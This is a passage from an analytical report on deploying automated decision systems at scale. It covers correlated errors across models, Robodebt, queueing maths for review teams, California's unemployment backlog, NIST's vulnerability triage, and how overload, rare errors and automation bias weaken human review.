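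The same pattern makes an error-free trial much less informative. If the agency drew its 6,000 test claims from three days, there is an 86% chance that all three were good days and the test found no errors. If errors were independent, a system with the same error rate would have only a 5% chance of passing.

The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption, and the agency would find it hard to measure the real value. But even a much smaller correlation matters. A correlation of 0.0005 doubles the variance at 2,000 claims a day and multiplies it by 11 at 20,000. Clerks also share errors, for instance when their manual is wrong, but ten clerks are less likely than one program to misread the same form in the same way.

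### Adding a second model

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues summarise Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) as finding that monoculture in hiring can leave the firms themselves worse off. By contrast, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a hiring market in which firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But some individuals can do badly even when overall welfare holds up, and a benefits claimant cannot take her claim to a competing agency the way a job applicant can try another employer.

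Having a second model, from another company, check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 language models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be less likely to catch one another's remaining errors.

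Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. The figures also leave out how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking all pairings in which at least one model is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Two models that seldom fail together score low, even if their wrong answers always match when they do.

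*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on a benchmark of Colombian law. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority did not always choose that answer. Some of the shortfall may come from weaker models in the vote rather than from shared errors.

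Using one model to grade another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was correct.

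None of these experiments measures f, which concerns one system's errors across different cases. But they suggest that before treating a second model's agreement as independent confirmation, an agency should check both models against cases that people have decided carefully.

### People who learn how the system decides

Some faults are also profitable to exploit, and once one person finds a way to do it, many others can copy the method. Suppose one claimant in 100,000 describes her circumstances in a way that happens to make the system approve a claim it should refuse. At 2,000 claims a day, the first such claim arrives after 50 days on average, and at 20,000 it arrives after five. From then on, the error rate depends on how fast the description spreads, which no earlier test could have measured. People also have more reason to look for such descriptions when a system is larger, because an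 adviser who finds one can sell it to more clients. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried on chat models suggest that effective wordings may exist.

People can also adapt honestly. An advice group might circulate a template that gets valid claims through quickly. Many claims would then use the same sentences, and if the system misread one of those sentences, it would make the same error on every claim that included it. The agency can respond, for example by checking for sudden runs of identical phrases, but only if staff have time to check.

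### Robodebt

A system's outputs can also overload the call centres and complaints offices that handle them. This happened in Australia with Robodebt, a government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not a model trained on data. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

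Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), staff investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk because manual investigation was expensive. An officer contacted the person, asked for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a person's annual income evenly over the period only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

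Under Robodebt, a computer sent the letters, and people had 21 days to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the system averaged their income over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result. For example, someone might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, the system would assign her A$500 in every fortnight, and she would appear to have hidden earnings during months when she had none.

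The department reached full volume in stages. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. In July 2016, the department began a limited online release to about 1,000 people. In September it began sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the cases it used to investigate in a year. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number.

The manual stage was a poor test of the full rollout. Glenn points out that everyone who responded during the manual stage had spoken to an officer, who could listen to explanations and make judgements. The department then removed this step. The 100,000 discrepancies in the manual stage were also generally higher-risk than the rest, so the full rollout may have included more people who owed nothing.

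Dropping that step made the volume possible. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, staff of the Ombudsman's office, write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that a person had intervened in every earlier investigation. They call the decision to accept averaged income "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain fortnightly pay records. The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase.

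Much of the work that officers had done passed to the people who received the letters, and many of them called for help. The first letters deliberately omitted the compliance helpline number to push people online, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Callers therefore tried Centrelink's general lines, where waits were long. The department had recruited and reassigned staff, but Glenn concluded that it had underestimated the demand and put too few resources into telephone services. One man called about a debt of A$92.28. After more than 47 minutes on the phone, including a long wait, he understood that the calculation seemed wrong and that he didn't need to do anything, but two days later he received a letter demanding payment.

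Complaints also reached the Ombudsman's office, where contacts about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. Yet the office received only 331 complaints about the online system's debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. Since 20,000 letters went out in a single week, this suggests that few people take a dispute to an outside body.

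Manual reassessment could reduce a debt dramatically. It cut one woman's debt from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55 and another's from A$5,874.53 to nothing, though in both cases a debt collector had already demanded the full amount. These examples come from complaints and are not a fair sample of all debts. Appeals to the tribunal seem to have had too little effect on the scheme itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases with significant legal or policy issues, which suggests that the existing arrangements had failed to do so.

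The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued when the report was released, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University, writing before the Royal Commission, put repayments at more than A$1 billion to over 400,000 people and noted that the scheme had not achieved the savings the government expected.

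### What scale added to an unlawful method

A larger call centre would have made the scheme easier to deal with, but averaging would have been unlawful at any volume. Australian law bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

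Scale determined how many people the method harmed and how hard it was for them to get a correction. Officers had previously used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the process. These calculations all shared the same error, a false assumption that earnings were steady. The department could have foreseen that averaging would become routine, because only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots.

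Even rates that did not change affected more people. Glenn found that about 20% of the people whom the department contacted explained the discrepancy and owed nothing, much as under the manual process. At 20,000 investigations a year, that is 4,000 people who owe nothing but have to account for earnings from years ago. At 783,000, it would be more than 150,000. The 20% is a weak measure of accuracy, because it leaves out people who owed nothing but never saw the letter.

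The unlawful method and the scale were separate faults, but the scale helped to produce the method. The expected savings depended on reviewing hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies, which the department could not afford to do by hand. Averaging let it raise debts without the evidence that officers used to collect. An organisation that plans a large increase in volume may similarly be tempted to drop its slowest step, which may be the one that made its decisions sound.

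### Learning from wider use

Wider use also exposes faults sooner and supplies the data to fix them. If one claim in 100,000 is unusual in some way, the agency will take about 500 days to see ten of them at 2,000 claims a day, but about 50 days at 20,000. Shared errors may be easier to notice than scattered ones, because 210 appeals about the same form make it clear where the problem is, and a single repair can prevent the next 210. Waymo likewise revised its confirmation checks after the blackout showed how they worked with a much larger fleet.

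Robodebt partly supports this. In January 2017, four months after the full rollout, the department analysed its complaints and found that people were confused by the letters and were calling the wrong unit. It added the helpline number, extended the deadline from 21 to 28 days and began sending the first letters by registered post. In February it tested a redesigned website with 26 customers. Glenn, who described complaints as a "free and valuable resource", thought the changes had made the system easier to use. He also thought that more testing and a slower rollout could have prevented many of the problems, so the department did not have to learn about them from so many people at once.

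The complaints mostly led to improvements in the letters and the website, while averaging continued. The department recorded complaints about fewer than 1% of the letters it had sent by the end of February 2017. Glenn suspected that this was partly because staff settled many disputes by reassessing the debt without recording a complaint. These corrections helped the individuals but made the scheme look more reliable than it was. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, although the department had never modelled how many were too high or too low. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on Glenn's recommendations, months before the Federal Court ruled against the scheme.

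The Royal Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, the department carried out another 681,292 reviews in the phase that began early that year, according to the Australian Government's response to the commission. Wider use had exposed the fault within months, before most of the people pursued under the scheme had received their letters.

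## When referrals exceed what reviewers can handle

Robodebt's letters went out faster than staff could answer the people who received them. An organisation can foresee this kind of overload by multiplying the number of cases it expects by the share that go to a person and the average time each review takes. It can then compare the total with the hours its reviewers have.

### Utilisation

For the benefits agency, the comparison is

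utilisation = (claims a day × referral rate × hours per review) ÷ review hours available a day

The ratio was 0.67 at approval, with 2,000 claims a day and 12 minutes per review. It rises in proportion to claims, reaching 0.85 at 2,550 claims a day and 1 at 3,000. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) uses the same ratio for AI systems that pass uncertain cases to experts, and requires it to stay below 1.

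When the ratio of referrals to review capacity is above 1, the team falls further behind every day. At 6,000 claims a day, the reviewers must either halve the time per referred claim to 6 minutes or add 300 claims a day to the backlog. If they let the backlog grow, 6,000 referred claims will be waiting after 20 working days, and a new one will wait about 20 working days for review.

At a ratio of exactly 1, average demand equals average capacity, but the backlog still has no upper limit. When reviewers finish early on a quiet day, they can't use the spare hours on claims that haven't arrived. On a busy day, the excess carries over to the next, and there is no spare capacity to make up for the lost hours. The backlog grows slowly enough that a manager could easily mistake the queue for a stable one. If claims arrive at random and review times vary moderately, the expected backlog is about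 300 claims after 250 working days and 600 after 1,000.

### Why waiting time warns late

Below 1, the queue settles around an average length, and the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait:

W = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × s

W is the mean time a claim waits before its review starts, ρ is utilisation and s is the mean review time. c² measures how uneven the review times are. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it is 0 if every review takes equally long. The formula assumes that there is one reviewer and that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate.

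To apply it, we treat the agency's ten reviewers as one person who works ten times as fast and needs 1.2 minutes per claim. We also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones increasingly rare. Then c² and the middle factor are both 1, and the wait is 1.2 minutes multiplied by ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). The last column of the table shows the result of a longer calculation that keeps the ten reviewers separate.

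| Claims a day | Utilisation | Mean wait, one fast reviewer | Mean wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 2.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2,550 | 0.85 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2,850 | 0.95 | 23 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2,970 | 0.99 | 119 minutes | 116 minutes |

The simpler calculation overestimates the wait when the team has time to spare, because a claim can go straight to whichever reviewer is free. The simplification makes little difference when the team is close to capacity.

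When claims grow from 2,000 to 2,850 a day, the mean wait rises by about 20 minutes, which claimants who expect to wait days for a decision would not notice. Yet another 5% growth would saturate the team. Utilisation is therefore an earlier sign of trouble than waiting time. It rises from 0.67 to 0.95 over the same period of growth, and at 2,550 claims a day a manager could have calculated that an 18% rise would use up the team's remaining hours. Actual waits may rise even later than the table shows, since the formula gives long-run averages and a queue takes time to build up after volume grows.

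Utilisation can mislead too. The hours available must exclude training, meetings and sick leave. The time per review should be the time a proper review takes, because reviewers under pressure may speed up. If the agency's staff cut their reviews to 6 minutes at 6,000 claims a day, utilisation would be 1 based on recorded times but 2 based on the original 12 minutes. The second figure better measures how far the agency has outgrown its approval.

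### Bursts and long reviews

The same average workload produces longer waits if some reviews take very long. Suppose 90% of reviews take 5 minutes and 10% take 75 minutes. The mean is still 12 minutes, but c² is about 3, and the formula gives twice the wait for exponential times, or 14 minutes at a utilisation of 0.85 and 46 minutes at 0.95. A claim arriving at a random moment is more likely to land during a long review than a short one because long reviews occupy more of the day. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the waits would be half those for exponential times.

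Bursts of claims have a similar effect. Kingman's approximation, published in 1961, replaces the middle factor of the formula with

(a² + c²) ÷ 2

where a² measures the unevenness of the gaps between arrivals in the same way that c² measures the unevenness of review times. For independent arrivals a² is 1, which gives the earlier formula again. If claims come in clusters and a² is 4, the mean wait with exponential review times is 17 minutes at a utilisation of 0.85 and 57 minutes at 0.95. The approximation is most accurate close to saturation.

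Neither kind of unevenness changes the point at which the team saturates, which depends only on averages. But a daily average can hide hours of overload. The agency's team can review 50 claims an hour. At 2,550 claims a day, it receives 255 referrals, for a utilisation of 0.85. If 150 of those referrals arrive in the first two hours, utilisation in that period is 1.5, and it ends with 50 claims waiting, an hour's work for the whole team. The reviewers catch up in the afternoon, so the day's figures look normal. Such a delay hardly matters for claims that can wait until the afternoon, but it mattered a great deal for Waymo's cars during the blackout.

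### Errors that come back as work

So far each review has been a single job that leaves the team when it is done. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add the work that mistakes create later. In their model, a team can either do a task by hand or check a draft that an AI system has produced. Some errors escape the check and return to the same team as corrections, complaints or audits. The human time that one AI-drafted task takes is

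T = r + M × R

where r is the time spent checking, M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if none does, and R is the time needed to put the error right. On average this is r plus the chance of an escaped error times the mean of R.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses, and each of these errors takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to correct. The AI-assisted task therefore takes 51 minutes on average, a saving of 15%, but the squared coefficient of variation (c²) of its duration is 1.25, compared with 0.10 for manual work. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination of shorter average tasks and longer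 queues the "variance wedge".

AI assistance shortens the wait only if

(1 + c²_AI) ÷ (1 + c²_manual) < (t_manual ÷ t_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI) ÷ (1 − ρ_manual)

where t is the mean human time per task and the labels mark the two ways of working. The left side is the added unevenness, and the right side is how much of it the time saving can make up for. In the example the left side is 2.05 and the right side 1.59, so the wait grows. The right side is larger when the manual team is close to saturation, because even a small saving then frees scarce capacity. If tasks arrive more often than one every 79 minutes or so, AI shortens the wait. At nine tasks every ten hours, it cuts the mean wait from about five hours to three.

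The size of the wedge depends on the model's simplifying assumption that checking and correction are one continuous job. In practice, a complaint usually arrives weeks after the decision, and staff can do other tasks in between. If corrections returned as separate jobs at unrelated times, the same formula would give a wait of 33 minutes before each job when a task arrives every two hours. That equals the wait with manual work, although a task with an escaped error would wait twice. The average workload is the same under either assumption.

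### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how much checking is worthwhile when other tasks are waiting. A reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the chance that it contains an error. Checking reduces the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly, but it delays everyone else in the queue. The reviewer does best to check only drafts whose estimated risk is above

threshold = θ ÷ (κ × K)

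Here θ is the cost of the delay that an extra unit of checking time imposes on the other tasks, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss if an error escapes. The time to spend on a draft above the threshold is

(1 ÷ κ) × log(estimated risk ÷ threshold)

As the queue grows, θ normally rises, and the threshold rises with it. Suppose congestion raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. A draft with a 10% risk now goes through unchecked, and a draft with a 40% risk is checked for a third as long as before. By these equations, checking reduces the risk of every draft above the threshold to the threshold itself, so the chance that an error survives in a checked draft also rises from 5% to 20%.

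Risky drafts may be more common in busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in a numerical example, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error unchecked, just when such drafts had become more frequent.

Checking less is rational here only if K includes everyone's losses. A benefits agency that counts its own correction time, but not the rent a claimant cannot pay, will set K too low and check too little even on quiet days. The argument also covers only what a reviewer should do to minimise total cost. Experiments are needed to find out how accurately people work in haste.

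### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team that cannot keep up by hand can catch up with AI assistance under two conditions. Checking a draft and correcting its escaped errors must take less human time on average than doing the task by hand, and a large enough share of tasks must go through the AI system. The smallest sufficient share is

(n × t_manual − C) ÷ [n × (t_manual − t_AI)]

where n is the number of tasks a day and C is the human time available. The numerator is the excess work, and the denominator is the time the team would save if AI drafted every task.

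Suppose the benefits agency grows to 4,000 claims a day and refers 400 of them for review. At 12 minutes each, these need 80 hours of review a day, but the agency's reviewers have only 60. The agency buys a second system that drafts a decision on each referred claim. Checking a draft takes 5 minutes. One draft in 20 contains an error that the reviewer misses and that takes an hour to correct later, which adds an average of 3 minutes per claim. Using a draft therefore saves 4 minutes per claim, and the agency must use drafts for more than 75% of referred claims to bring the work below 60 hours. If each correction took two hours, a claim with a draft would take an average of 11 minutes. Even with drafts for every referred claim, the work would then take about 73 hours a day, and the backlog would keep growing.

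Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the calculation is only as reliable as the record of corrections. If auditors, another department or, as with Robodebt, the people affected have to deal with the errors, using AI looks cheaper than it is.

All of these results are mathematical derivations, and the examples use illustrative numbers. Bartolucci and Vivo did not test the model on workplace records. They write that an organisation testing it would have to follow tasks after completion and record which ones come back, and that rare, time-consuming corrections would take a long time to measure. They also treat the team as a single pool of time, although in practice a few senior reviewers may be the bottleneck. The condition that demand must stay below capacity rests on much simpler reasoning and needs none of these assumptions.

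### California's unemployment claims in 2020

California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, went far past saturation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its software, which used fixed rules rather than a trained model, settled straightforward claims and sent the rest to staff. Richardson and Pahlka (2020), who led the team the governor appointed to investigate the delays, found in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that the department received an average of 60,368 online claims a day in one week of August 2020. The software sent 40% of them, or 24,147 a day, to staff who had never completed more than 2,400 a day in 2019 or 2020. Utilisation was therefore about 10. An experienced processor could complete 24 claims a day, so keeping up would have taken about 1,000 experienced processors.

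From November 2019 to January 2020, the department handled an average of 2,312 manual claims a day, by all accounts in reasonable time. If its capacity was 2,400 a day, its utilisation was already 0.96 and growth of 4% would have saturated it, though waiting times gave little sign of this. The figure of 2,400 is the highest recorded output and may not be the true capacity, but the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (2020) also describes the department as having "just enough experienced staff" when workload was low.

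The department's backlog figures did not measure its workload well either. In December 2020 it reported about 685,700 backlogged claims. The California State Auditor's *EDD's Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021) found that only about 17,500 of these were unpaid because staff had not finished work on them. For about half of the total, the department was waiting for claimants to confirm that they were still eligible. The published total also left out some of the work that the department had put off. Managers would have learned more from the number of hours of work outstanding than from the number of claims.

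Forecasts would also have helped, since a manager can calculate utilisation for next month's expected volume as easily as for today's. In October 2020 the managers planned the next three months assuming that new claims would stay at the latest week's level, although claims had risen by an average of 25% between October and January in the previous five years. The department's forecasters predicted a 21% rise, but the managers did not use the forecast, partly because the forecasters had overestimated October's claims.

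### Letting cases wait or shortening reviews

Hiring reviewers to relieve an overload can make it worse at first. EDD hired more than 5,000 people and took experienced staff off claims to train them, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. One important task, recalculating a benefit after a manual check, came to take two to five times as long, partly because experienced staff were busy training and partly because staff were working from home. Until new reviewers are ready, an overloaded organisation has to choose among other responses. The table shows what each would mean for the benefits agency at 6,000 claims a day.

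| Response | What the agency does | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|
| Let cases wait | Adds 300 referred claims a day to the backlog | Claimants with referred claims |
| Shorten reviews | Spends 6 minutes on each claim | Claimants whose errors reviewers miss |
| Refer fewer | Cuts the referral rate from 10% to 5% | People whose doubtful claims the system now decides alone |
| Approve by default | Pays 300 referred claims a day without review | Taxpayers, and claimants who later have to repay |
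| Stop intake | Turns away 3,000 new claims a day | People who cannot yet apply |

The last four only bring utilisation down to 1, where the backlog can still grow without limit. To return to 0.85 by referring fewer claims, for example, the agency would need to cut its referral rate to 4.25%.

Letting cases wait keeps each review thorough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, makes this a rule by capping the review time in each period. Reviewers then never have more work than they can do properly, but the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also limits what enters the queue. Without such a limit, thorough review means longer waits for the people in the queue. In California, more than 800,000 claimants in the regular unemployment programme waited longer than 21 days for their first payment on claims filed from April to September 2020. Many rang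 to ask what had happened, but at the start of the surge the call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls.

Shorter reviews are hard for an outsider to detect, and they may save less time than they seem to. Suppose 6-minute reviews let through one extra error in every 20 referred claims, and each error takes two hours to correct. The corrections add an average of 6 minutes per referred claim, which cancels the saving. They also come after the claimant has received the wrong decision.

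### Referring fewer cases

A deployer can also change the rule that decides which cases go to a person, usually by letting the system act on its own at a somewhat lower level of certainty. This reduces the reviewers' workload, but the deployer accepts more risk. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* describes a system that makes this change automatically, raising its permitted error rate when reviewers are short of time so that it refers fewer cases.

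Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out when this is worth doing. Their model weighs the expected harm from an automated error against the effort and delay of a review. The best policy refers fewer cases as the backlog grows, and more when the AI system becomes less reliable, for instance because the kind of case has changed. These two adjustments conflict when a system deteriorates during a busy period. Beyond a certain combination of load and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. Wang and Rachev assume that the operator always knows how reliable the system currently is. The hospitals whose sepsis alerts surged in 2020 did not know this, so in practice operators may increase referrals too late.

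Referring fewer cases does little harm if the referrals were finding few real problems. Richardson and Pahlka judged this to be the case in California, where identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims sent to staff. Some rules flagged a claim because the applicant had given a middle initial that was missing from another government database. Of 183,167 cases in the identity verification database for May to July 2020, staff judged 804 to be impostors. That is 0.44%, though the report gives it as 0.04%. Richardson and Pahlka halved the rate because appeal judges had overturned 53% of the identity decisions that reached them. The Legislative Analyst's Office put the yield at about one fraudulent claim for every 500 flagged. An experienced processor handling 24 claims a day would take about 21 days to work through 500.

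Richardson and Pahlka wanted to switch off some of these rules until a better identity check was ready. EDD objected that a surge in claims was the wrong time to relax its defences against fraud, and delayed. By Richardson and Pahlka's account, the delay sent hundreds of thousands of extra claims to staff. They also pointed out that the fraud in the news had passed through the automated route anyway. The low yield suggests that these checks were a poor use of reviewers' limited time. It does not prove that there was little fraud, since reviewers may have missed some. In September 2020 the department flagged about 250,000 claims filed from suspicious addresses.

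In October 2020 EDD introduced ID.me, a commercial service that verifies identity online. Together with looser filing rules, it raised the share of online claims settled without staff from about 57% to over 90%. But in the first eight weeks, almost 144,000 legitimate applicants, about 20%, could not get through the check and had to apply by telephone or on paper, which also made more work for staff. It was also unclear whether the planned reduction was large enough. Richardson and Pahlka had calculated that automating 94% of claims would leave 3,622 a day for staff, and wrote that the department could handle these. But 3,622 is one and a half times the highest daily output they reported, so the plan depended on getting experienced staff back to processing claims.

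The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recently made a similar choice about reports of software flaws. Its staff add severity scores and lists of affected products, which security teams use to decide what to repair first. The number of reports rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Staff processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", Harold Booth of NIST said at a conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, staff have routinely processed only reports that meet priority criteria. NIST also shortened the official queue by moving backlogged reports published before March 2026, unexamined, into a category called "Not Scheduled".

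NIST admits that the criteria may miss some serious flaws, and lets users request a particular report by email. This helps a security team that already suspects a problem, but a team that doesn't know how severe a flaw is has less reason to ask. Part of the risk therefore passes to organisations that depended on NIST to tell them. Still, NIST kept flaws known to be exploited at the front of the queue, and because it announced the change and published its criteria, users can at least see which work it has stopped doing.

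### Approving by default

Approval by default lets a case take effect even though a rule has flagged it for review, so people are paid quickly but any review comes afterwards. In March 2020, EDD began paying claimants without deciding most questions about their eligibility, such as whether someone who had left a job had good cause. By December it had accumulated about 12.7 million possible eligibility issues, affecting up to 2.4 million people. At the department's estimate of 30 minutes each, even half of them would take more than three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,600 full-time workers. An EDD manager thought this overstated how many issues needed substantial work.

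For eight weeks, the department also stopped requiring claimants to confirm every two weeks that they remained eligible. It paid nearly 1.7 million people more than $5.5 billion for those weeks, and months later asked them for the missing confirmations. About 1.1 million had provided them by late November.

The State Auditor accepted that these decisions probably got money to people sooner, when many needed it for food and rent. But they also removed a barrier to fraud, and people who had claimed in good faith might have to repay money they had already spent. The department could waive some repayments, but it had not yet worked out which. A wrongful payment is usually easier to reverse than an eviction after a wrongful refusal, so approval by default can be reasonable in a benefits system. The same default would be much harder to defend for a driverless car at a junction. Where the default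 goes against the person, as in Robodebt, those who lack the time or knowledge to object are harmed immediately.

### Stopping intake

An organisation can also stop accepting cases. On 19 September 2020 EDD stopped taking new online claims for two weeks. It collected people's contact details and promised to invite them back on 5 October, with claims backdated to cover the gap. In a letter to the governor, EDD (2020) reported 591,016 initial claims that were more than 21 days old. It expected to clear its backlog by late January 2021, rather than after the start of July if it changed nothing.

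A pause by itself mostly postpones work, because people who have lost their jobs still need to claim when it ends, and their claims may arrive all at once. EDD planned to use the two weeks to install ID.me and move its most skilled staff to old claims, so that fewer of the delayed claims would need review and more staff would be available to review them. The department argued that many new claimants would be paid sooner this way than if they had entered the old system. Claimants who could not afford to wait two weeks still had to. Backdating restores the amount they are owed, but the money arrives too late for bills due during the pause.

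## How well people review when they are overloaded

How useful an hour of review is depends on the errors the reviewer catches in it, but queueing formulas treat every hour as equally useful. A growing queue leaves less time for each case. Working with AI can also weaken review even when there is no queue, because reviewers see few errors, get used to agreeing with the machine, and do less of the underlying work themselves.

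### Less time for each case

*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a pilot experiment in which five radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 at about twice that speed. They missed something major in 6 of the 60 reports at normal speed and 16 of the 60 at the faster speed. Because only five radiologists took part, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

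Detection varies much less with speed among radiologists who set their own pace. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers 4,862 bowel scans from routine practice. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. On that trend, doubling the time would add about 5%. The faster radiologists may have been the ones who could work fast safely. They were also hardly rushed, since a normal scan took half an hour on average. Reviewers probably find most problems in the first minutes of a check, so cutting into those minutes does more damage than cutting later ones.

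Suppose haste affected reviewers at the invented benefits agency as it affected the five radiologists, raising the share of wrong suggestions they miss from 10% to 27%. At 6,000 claims a day, the 600 referred claims contain six seriously wrong suggestions. Reviewers who spend 6 minutes on each claim would miss 1.6 of them, compared with 0.6 if they had the full 12 minutes. If they instead spent 12 minutes on each of half the claims and left the rest unreviewed, 3.3 would get through. Reviewing every claim in a hurry is therefore better unless reviewers miss more than 55% of the errors.

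Managers may not notice when overload lowers the quality of review. According to *Radiology reporting*, reporting speed has become a measure of a department's quality, often without regard to how good the reports are. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists staff shortages and excess workload among the possible causes of error, so the same pressure could improve a department's score on speed and make its reports worse.

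### When errors are rare

People also miss more when there is little to find. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search images that imitated baggage X-rays. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Training does not remove the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists, airport security staff, and drivers looking for hazards.

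Untrained people may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these come from different settings, and rarity may not explain all of them.

More time does not seem to stop people from missing rare targets. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right, and it also produced more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, bigger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026),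 in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. So even if an agency hires enough reviewers to restore 12 minutes per claim, they may still overlook rare errors.

Deployers often upgrade a system as they expand it, and the upgrade, unlike the growth itself, can make errors rarer. If one suggestion in 100 is seriously wrong, a reviewer at the agency who handles 20 claims a day sees a serious error about once a week. If an upgrade cut the rate to one in 1,000, she would see one about every ten weeks. Suppose her miss rate then rose from 10% to 40%. The number of errors reaching claimants would fall by 60%, instead of the 90% expected if her miss rate had stayed the same. Claimants would be better off overall, but the agency would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch nine errors out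 of ten.

### Agreeing with the machine

Unlike the searchers in the baggage experiments, a person reviewing AI output usually sees the system's answer first, and may accept it without enough checking. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

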